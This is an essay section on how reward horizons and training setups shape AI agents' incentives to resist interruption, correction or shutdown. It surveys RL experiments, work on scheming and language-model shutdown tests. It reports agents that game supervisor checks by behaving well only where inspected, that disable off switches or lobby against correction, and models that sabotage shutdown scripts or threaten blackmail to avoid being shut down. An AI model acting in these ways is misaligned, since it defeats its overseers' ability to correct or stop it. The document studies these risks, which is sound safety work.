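Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, can differ in whether they ignore interventions. Researchers had suspected that the dividing line was between these and off-policy algorithms, which can learn about another policy. The paper compares two versions of SARSA, both on-policy. Empirical SARSA learns from the action the agent actually took, and Virtual SARSA from one its own policy would have picked. Virtual SARSA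 ignores interventions, just as Q-learning does.

They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. In one of their environments, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. In the simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, the same behaviours earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

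The other two environments are gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. One contains the off switch described earlier. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Langlois and Everitt shrank this second gridworld to make learning easier. The table shows what each algorithm learned. The average rewards follow from the rules of the simulation task.

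| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

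An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy does better by behaving well where the supervisor looks and exploiting a flaw in the reward elsewhere. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA earn the least, because the supervisor catches them every time they reach the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two may nevertheless be the best choice, because their behaviour reveals the flaw to the supervisor.

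Q-learning and Virtual SARSA drink the whisky because they ignore the random moves that follow, just as they ignore the operator's interventions. An agent that can't learn to resist interruption for this reason may also fail to learn that it is damaging itself.

The simulation results were the same in all 100 training runs. The off-switch results, from 15 runs, were less stable for Virtual SARSA, which became more likely to disable the switch near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate, which made individual runs fluctuate between strategies.

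### When shutdown is part of the environment

These guarantees cover interventions that the algorithm treats as changes to the agent's action. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can often treat the same intervention as a change in the state of the world instead. Q-learning then takes the intervention into account.

In the button example, shutdown is an ordinary event after which the agent earns nothing, so even the best action in the stopped state is worth 0. A Q-learning agent with γ = 0.98 that learned accurate values would therefore value running at 33.6 with a working button and 50 with a disabled one. It would give up 5 units to disable the button, as any other agent with that discount factor would. If the operator instead only makes the agent stand still for a while, and the algorithm treats this as an imposed action, Q-learning values running at 50 with or without a working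 button, and the agent won't give up anything to disable it.

A permanent shutdown doesn't fit the second description well, because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and it can't leave a permanent shutdown.

The agents in the rocks-and-diamonds world have the same limitation. If the user's tile switched the agent off instead of correcting its weights, even the agent that ignores changes to its reward function would expect 0 from the short route and 13 from the detour, so it would avoid the user. The same agent would accept a correction that made it work against its present objective.

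A designer could avoid this problem by treating shutdown as a kind of correction. The user would install a reward function that gives reward only for being switched off, and the agent would then shut itself down. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function wouldn't try to prevent this. If the update failed, however, the user would have to cut the power, and the agent might already have protected its power supply.

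An instruction to change behaviour can also be part of a reward function that never changes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. It can build ten cars per step, earning 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button to stop petrol production, and from then on each petrol car earns −2. Instead of building ten cars in a step, the agent can build nine petrol cars and use its remaining capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed later.

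If the agent doesn't lobby, it earns 120 before the press and 190 afterwards, or 310 in total. If each step of lobbying delays the press by one step, it can lobby for 19 steps, postpone the press to the end of the run and earn 462 in total. The agent would still lobby if it ignored changes to its reward function, because the function never changes and the press is an event that lowers its later rewards.

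In one version, Holtman removes the incentive by raising the reward for electric cars to 2 after the press, so the agent loses nothing. If the reward is 2.5, the agent lobbies for an earlier press. Designers would have to set the balancing reward before starting the agent, since the agent could lobby over any amount that people chose later. Holtman proposes, based on an idea of Armstrong's, that the agent calculate it when someone presses the button.

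### How the horizon limits an agent's interest in its objective

The agents in Everitt and colleagues' analysis add up rewards to the end of an episode, so they have a deadline. An agent that foresees a correction therefore has less reason to avoid it as the episode nears its end.

Suppose the agent earns 1 per step by its present reward function, and would earn −1 per step by that same function after a correction. Each step after a correction then reduces its total reward by 2, compared with no correction. If the operator has a 1% chance of correcting the agent after each step, the agent gains 2·G(n) from preventing corrections with n steps left, where G(n) is the gain from preventing shutdown in the button example.

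| Steps left | Loss from an immediate, certain correction | Gain from removing a 1% risk of correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 73.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 40 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.88 |

Giving up 5 units to prevent corrections is worthwhile when at least 24 steps remain, compared with 34 for preventing shutdown. An agent with a rolling window always gives up the 5 units to prevent corrections if its window is at least 24 steps long, and never does if it is shorter.

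If the agent would still earn 0.9 per step after correction, measured by its current objective, then preventing the correction would gain it only 3.7 with 100 steps left, so it wouldn't give up 5 units to do so.

An operator might also want to correct the deadline itself. Suppose 10 steps remain and the operator extends the deadline by 1,000. The extra steps don't count toward the agent's present objective, but after the correction it might spend 5 of the next 10 steps building something that yields nothing until after the old deadline. An agent that foresees this would give up as much as 5 units to avoid the extension, even though the extension would let it run much longer.

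### Planning to resist tomorrow

Foresight also matters when the agent's preferences change over time. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) studies people with a present bias, who give every later date less weight than the present. In the simplest version, everything later counts half as much, however distant it is.

Suppose that an agent that resists interruption loses 5 units immediately and saves 8 units later, and that it values future units at half. Resisting today is worth −5 + 8/2 = −1, so the agent doesn't do it. Viewed from today, resisting tomorrow is worth (−5 + 8)/2 = 1.5, because both amounts are in the future. A naive agent therefore plans to resist tomorrow. The next day, the loss is immediate again, so the agent postpones again and never resists.

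This calculation assumes that waiting adds no risk, so the agent can still save the full 8 tomorrow. A risk of interruption before then would make the plan to resist tomorrow less attractive, but the agent still wouldn't resist today, because that would be worth −1. The risk matters if resisting saves 12. Resisting today is then worth 1 and resisting tomorrow is worth 3.5, so the naive agent waits unless the chance of losing the opportunity overnight is above about 71%. If waiting is safe and there is a last day on which it can resist, the agent leaves the button alone until that day and then resists, so its earlier behaviour gives an operator no warning.

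With a saving of 8, a sophisticated agent knows that tomorrow's self won't give up the 5 units that resisting takes. It doesn't resist today either, because resisting now is worth −1 and waiting is worth 0. But if it can bind its later self, for example by scheduling a program that disables the button tomorrow, it would give up as much as 1.5 units today to do so, which makes the naive agent safer for the operator.

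When resistance brings an immediate benefit and a later loss, the bias has the opposite effect. Suppose that overriding an interruption saves 5 units of work now but leads to an inspection that takes 8 units later. Overriding today is worth 5 − 8/2 = 1, so the agent does it. The day before, it valued the same act at (5 − 8)/2 = −1.5 and planned to comply. A naive agent keeps expecting to comply next time. A sophisticated agent would give up to 1.5 units the day before to bind its later self to comply, which in this case helps the operator.

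However, a sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself may act even sooner than a naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with a person who has one free cinema ticket and four Saturdays to use it, with films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order. Someone without a present bias waits for the last film. If present bias halves the value of any later film, the naive person gives in on the third Saturday, because 8 now beats half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees giving in later and so goes on the first Saturday.

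The sophisticated person foresees giving in on the third Saturday. On the second, the person would therefore choose 5 now over half of 8. On the first, the person chooses 3 now over half of 5, and so sees the worst film. An agent with one chance to override its operator would use it at the first opportunity if the immediate gain from overriding grew in the same way.

Sophistication also leads to earlier action when the cost comes first. In a companion example, a person must skip one of four films to write a report. Someone without a present bias skips the first film, the sophisticated person skips the second, and the naive person keeps postponing and misses the best one. The naive person writes the report only because it has a final due date. An agent that doesn't have to resist at all has no such date. At its last opportunity, it would again weigh an immediate cost of 5 against half of the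 later benefit of 8, and leave the button alone.

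## Evidence from trained systems

The agents in the button example know their objective and maximise it exactly. A trained system learns only from its past rewards, which developers often collect in episodes of fixed length. If such episodes taught a system to act as though it had a fixed deadline, it would lose less from an interruption later in an episode. Small reinforcement-learning agents do learn to act this way, but only under some training setups. The evidence on language models is less direct.

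### Episodes with and without a clock

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two uses of time limits. A limit can be part of the task, as when a robot has to travel as far as it can in 300 steps. Designers can also use one when training an agent that they want to work indefinitely, restarting it every few hundred steps only to give it more varied experience.

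If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues call an agent time-aware if its input includes the remaining time. In their simplest example, an agent can stay where it is and get no reward, or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and −1 at every later step. A time-aware agent can learn the best plan, which is to jump at the last step. An agent that isn't time-aware can't tell which step is the last, so its best plan is never to jump.

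In another example, a car has to reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. Suppose the exit is one place ahead. With one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, queueing first and then overtaking if needed gives a 90% chance of reaching the exit, while overtaking first gives 88%. The time-aware agents learned to adapt their risks to the time left in this way.

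The researchers also trained agents on 19 standard simulated control tasks, with and without a clock. In one task, a one-legged robot hops forward for 300 time steps. The agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which gained it extra distance because the task ended before it had to recover from the fall. The agent without a clock didn't learn to do this. The leap is a harmless example of how a fixed deadline makes an agent indifferent to damage that comes after it.

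A second result comes from a task that involves balancing a pole for up to 1,000 steps. The time-aware agent's estimate of its future reward, which is what it would lose by being interrupted, fell as the limit approached, as expected for an agent with a deadline. The agent without a clock learned a single estimate and kept it throughout.

Suppose that the agent in the button example trains on 100-step episodes without a clock or discounting and earns 1 per step, and that nobody interrupts it. If it averages the total reward that followed each step, it will always expect 50.5 more. Many algorithms instead use bootstrapping, updating the estimate for one step from the estimate for the next. Such an agent finds that the episode ends after one step in a hundred, treats this as a constant 1% risk, and always expects 100 more. In both cases its estimated stake is as large at step 95 as at step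 1, as it would be with a rolling horizon, although every episode had a fixed end.

### Looking past the time limit

When designers want an agent to work indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues recommend continuing to bootstrap at the time limit. The agent then moves its estimate towards one of two targets, where r is the reward it has just received:

- if the task itself has ended: r
- otherwise, even if the time limit has just stopped the episode: r + γ·(estimated value of the next state)

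For an agent with a real deadline, the target at the time limit is just the reward, r. Bootstrapping adds a second term, the discounted value of the next state, so the agent doesn't learn that its rewards stop there. With γ = 0.98, a steady reward of 1 and a time limit at step 100, the target at that step is 1 with a deadline and 1 + 0.98 × 50 = 50 with bootstrapping.

In a small grid world, one corner is worth 50 and the opposite corner 20, each move subtracts 1, and episodes last three steps. The time-aware agent went to the nearest goal if it had time to reach it and otherwise stayed put. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on the grid. In the hopping task, an agent trained this way on episodes of 200 steps went on hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours. An observer could have inferred very little about that agent's horizon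 from the length of its training episodes.

These experiments are old, and each trained its agents from scratch on a single task. The more recent experiments described earlier don't change the basic point. Access to the elapsed time also helped hyperbolic agents in Atari games, and DReST training showed that designers can directly shape an agent's attitude to the length of its run.

### Incentives from an outer training loop

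An agent can learn a longer horizon than its designers intended if a second training process acts on it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied agents whose learning algorithm counts only the present reward (γ = 0). Such an agent could still earn more over time by changing its surroundings, but its algorithm doesn't train it to do so. The researchers call this incentive hidden, and asked what would cause an agent to act on it.

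Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward at each step.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. If the agent counts only its present reward, it should defect.

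Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. The reward and the discount factor did not change, but agents that had cooperated at earlier steps tended to have higher rewards when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

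A longer horizon is only part of the explanation, because the effect appeared even when the outer loop compared agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperation correlates with high rewards even if the algorithm ignores future rewards. The same correlation can mislead an agent with no outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

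An outer loop could undo the safety of one-step agents in the button example in the same way. If it compares policies by their average total reward over many 100-step runs, it would keep those that disable the button at the start, because doing so raises the average from 63.4 to 95. This would happen even though no agent was trained to value its later rewards. A developer who tries several versions of a system and keeps the one that performs best over a month applies similar pressure by hand.

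Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect by moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of an agent's cooperation went to the next agent. This brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most settings, but it still reached 20% with ten agents and a comparison at every step.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where a program learned to predict which articles users would click. Over 20 runs, the outer loop made the program accurate sooner but also produced larger changes in users' interests and faster changes in who used the service. Only programs that were more than 60% accurate caused more change than those trained without an outer loop. The researchers had built these influences into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence that an outer loop can bring out such an incentive, but it does not show how often this happens in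 real services.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

A system might also care about what happens after an episode even if its training never rewarded that. Carlsmith (2023) examines this possibility in *Scheming AIs* because it is a condition for scheming, by which he means performing well in training in order to gain power later, and a system whose goals end with the episode has no use for power afterwards.

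Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit people would naturally pick out, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training pushes a system to take account of the consequences of its actions. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the designers had a single step in mind, but the outer loop made the incentivised episode longer. Carlsmith calls a goal beyond-episode only if it extends past the incentivised episode.

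He considers two ways such goals could arise. A system may acquire them before it knows anything about how training works, for instance because it learned to value some result and nothing in training limited that value to a particular period. Or training may produce them because they lead to high scores. A system that wants something later has a reason to do well now so that training leaves its goal unchanged, and the high score then reinforces the goal.

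The case for expecting such goals is that training can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a system trains on 100-step tasks, and its actions in one task have no effect on anything afterwards. A system whose goal covers 100 steps will then score the same as one whose goal covers 1,000, so the scores won't make training favour the shorter goal. A system also can't apply a time limit unless it can tell when the limit comes, and the agents without a clock couldn't tell.

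However, a long-range goal will sometimes reduce a system's reward. A system that uses 5 of its 100 steps to prepare for later earns 95, and training will favour one that earns 100. Designers can create such conflicts deliberately, for example by offering a system 20 units after the episode if it gives up 5 during it, and training it to decline. Carlsmith discusses this kind of adversarial training as a way to counter beyond-episode goals. It works less well on a system that recognises the offer as a test, since declining the 20 units may be the best way to keep its long-range goal.

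The experiments with small agents support the view that a system's horizon follows what training rewards, provided that outer loops and bootstrapping count as part of training. The MONA experiments of 2025 also support this view, since agents trained on one-step rewards did not learn the multi-step hacks that ordinary training produced. But neither the hopping robots nor the prisoner's-dilemma agents could have recognised that they were in training, and Carlsmith's second route depends on that ability. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about systems that can recognise when they are in training.

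### Language models in games that may end

Language models allow another kind of test, because a researcher can tell the model when an interaction will end. Several studies have done this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is worthwhile mainly because it affects how the other player behaves in later rounds.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Two cooperating players earned 3 points each, two defecting players earned 1 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 5, while the cooperator earned 0. In the prompt, they told the model the probability of ending and instructed it to maximise its total score.

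A constant chance p of ending after each round works like geometric discounting with γ = 1 − p. Against an opponent that cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, permanent cooperation is worth 3/p and permanent defection is worth 5 + (1 − p)/p. Cooperation is better if p is below 50%. At 10%, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, but at 75%, cooperation is worth 4 and defection 5.3. The table shows how often two small models cooperated.

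| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Google's model nearly stopped cooperating when matches were likely to end soon, while OpenAI's cooperated even more. In a sample from the 75% tournament, 146 of 148 written explanations by Google's model mentioned the time horizon, compared with 3 of 10 by OpenAI's. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as unsuccessful strategies died out, so some of the difference may be due to which opponents the models faced. Because the chance of ending stayed the same within a match, the design can test whether a model responds to the size of its stake in the future, but not whether that response fades as a deadline approaches.

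In a game with a known last round, defecting in that round has no later consequences. If both players expect defection then, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. People don't follow it fully, and typically still cooperate 10–20% of the time in the final round.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and 7,668 ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate also dropped to zero in the last round. Other models cooperated in most games to the end, and their reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit.

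Gemini's pattern can be the best reply to an opponent that copies Gemini's previous move. With Payne and Alloui-Cros's rewards, cooperating for all ten rounds against such an opponent earns 30, defecting only in the last earns 32, and defecting in the last two earns 30. A model can thus take full account of a deadline and still behave for nine rounds much like one that ignores it, so someone who watched only those rounds would not have predicted the defection in the tenth.

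Other results suggest that the response to a known end varies with the model and the game. The agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) changed its behaviour more gradually. It chose 3.75 units while cooperating, 4.5 in round 9, and 5.25 in the final round, which was the most profitable choice for that round alone. A 32-billion-parameter model in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cooperated more when the prompt gave a probability of continuing than when it gave a fixed end. But it did not reason backwards from the last round, and seemed to associate each kind of game with a general strategy. In the 15-round games of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), where the prompt didn't mention an end, models cooperated 89–95% of the time through the last round.

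These studies show that some language models adjust their behaviour to a deadline described in the prompt. Because the prompt supplies both the deadline and any instruction to score points, the results provide little evidence about whether training has given a model a horizon of its own, which it would apply in a task with no stated deadline.

### Working near a context limit

Language models face one kind of deadline in ordinary use. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task may fill it. Anthropic says in its developer guidance that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can track how much of this space remains and may try to wrap up its work as it approaches the limit.

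Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed the same behaviour when it adopted the model. Near its context limit, Sonnet 4.5 began summarising its progress and settled sooner on fixes that would finish a task. Cognition called this "context anxiety" and found that it could hurt performance.

An agent rewarded for finishing by a deadline should wrap up early if unfinished work is worth nothing after the limit, though a model could also have learned the habit from examples of people finishing work before a cut-off. Both companies describe what they saw in use, and separating these explanations would require a controlled comparison.

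As a remedy, Anthropic suggests telling the model that the system will automatically condense its context, so it can continue indefinitely and shouldn't stop early. This resembles telling an agent that the operator will renew its term, which can greatly increase what it has at stake near the end of its current term. These reports cover only how a language model finishes its work, so they don't show whether such a message changes how it responds to being stopped.

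### Shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, directly tested how language models respond to being stopped. They gave each model a series of simple maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the machine would shut down when the model asked for its next problem. The researchers recorded whether the model interfered with the shutdown so that it could carry on.

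In the first results, from May 2025, the notice came after the third problem, and the models had instructions to allow the shutdown. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, OpenAI's codex-mini interfered in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time.

The later, larger study covered 13 models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs when they were not instructed to allow it. When the user's message asked them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

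Resistance depends on where the instruction appears as well as how it is worded. Palisade found that o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of 1,000 runs when the instruction was in the system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions. A one-week replication published by BlueDot Impact found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 8–22%.

### Instructions or self-preservation

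In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The team rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Notice comes during the task, no earlier mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say in advance that the model must comply | 84% |
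| Instructions give shutdown priority and explain how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the notice says a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Notice comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure. In the 93% of runs counted as failures in the first row, the model often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the relevant files rather than sabotage the shutdown. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs, as did o4-mini in all 100 runs of the BlueDot replication. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

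The model's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. When the model failed to comply despite the advance warning, it usually wrote that it had to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these cases it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concludes that the test is too noisy to measure a preference for survival, though it doesn't rule out a mild one.

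Palisade's researchers give a similar explanation. ScienceAlert reports that they attribute the resistance to a drive to complete the assigned task, which they think may be harder to control than a wish to survive. The disagreement is mostly about what clear instructions prove. In the discussion of the DeepMind report, one critic argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is following exactly the reasoning the standard argument predicts. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning in one case without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every case where the reasoning might lead to harm.

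A defender of the report replied that goals supplied by instructions are much safer than goals a model carries from one task to the next, because people can add an instruction to put obedience first. Another commenter suggested giving a model its goal through further training instead of a prompt, then testing whether it resists when no instructions conflict. This test would address the disagreement more directly than another change of wording.

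Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no serious harm, that it was a single task, and that most of the resistance that persisted despite an instruction came from one model. The behaviour in a different experiment is harder to attribute to unclear priorities. As Thorstad describes it, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This scenario was also artificial, but a wish to follow the user's instructions doesn't easily explain why the model chose a harmful act.

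### How much work was left

The maths tests provide little evidence on whether resistance declines as a deadline approaches. In every version with a shutdown during the task, the DeepMind team sent the notice at the model's third request for a problem, so the amount of work remaining did not vary. The closest evidence is that, under the original instructions, compliance rose from 7% when the shutdown came during the task to 100% when it came afterwards.

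That comparison fits an agent that loses nothing by stopping once its task is finished, and it counts against a strong wish to keep running for its own sake. It doesn't show what happens when a task is nearly finished. The model had to submit all its answers together at the end, so a shutdown just before then would lose the whole result. If only a complete submission counted, the model would have a lot to lose right up to the last problem, like the agent rewarded on completion. If it could submit each answer immediately for separate credit, it would have less to lose after each problem, as under a steady reward. A test that gives the shutdown notice at only one point can't distinguish these patterns.
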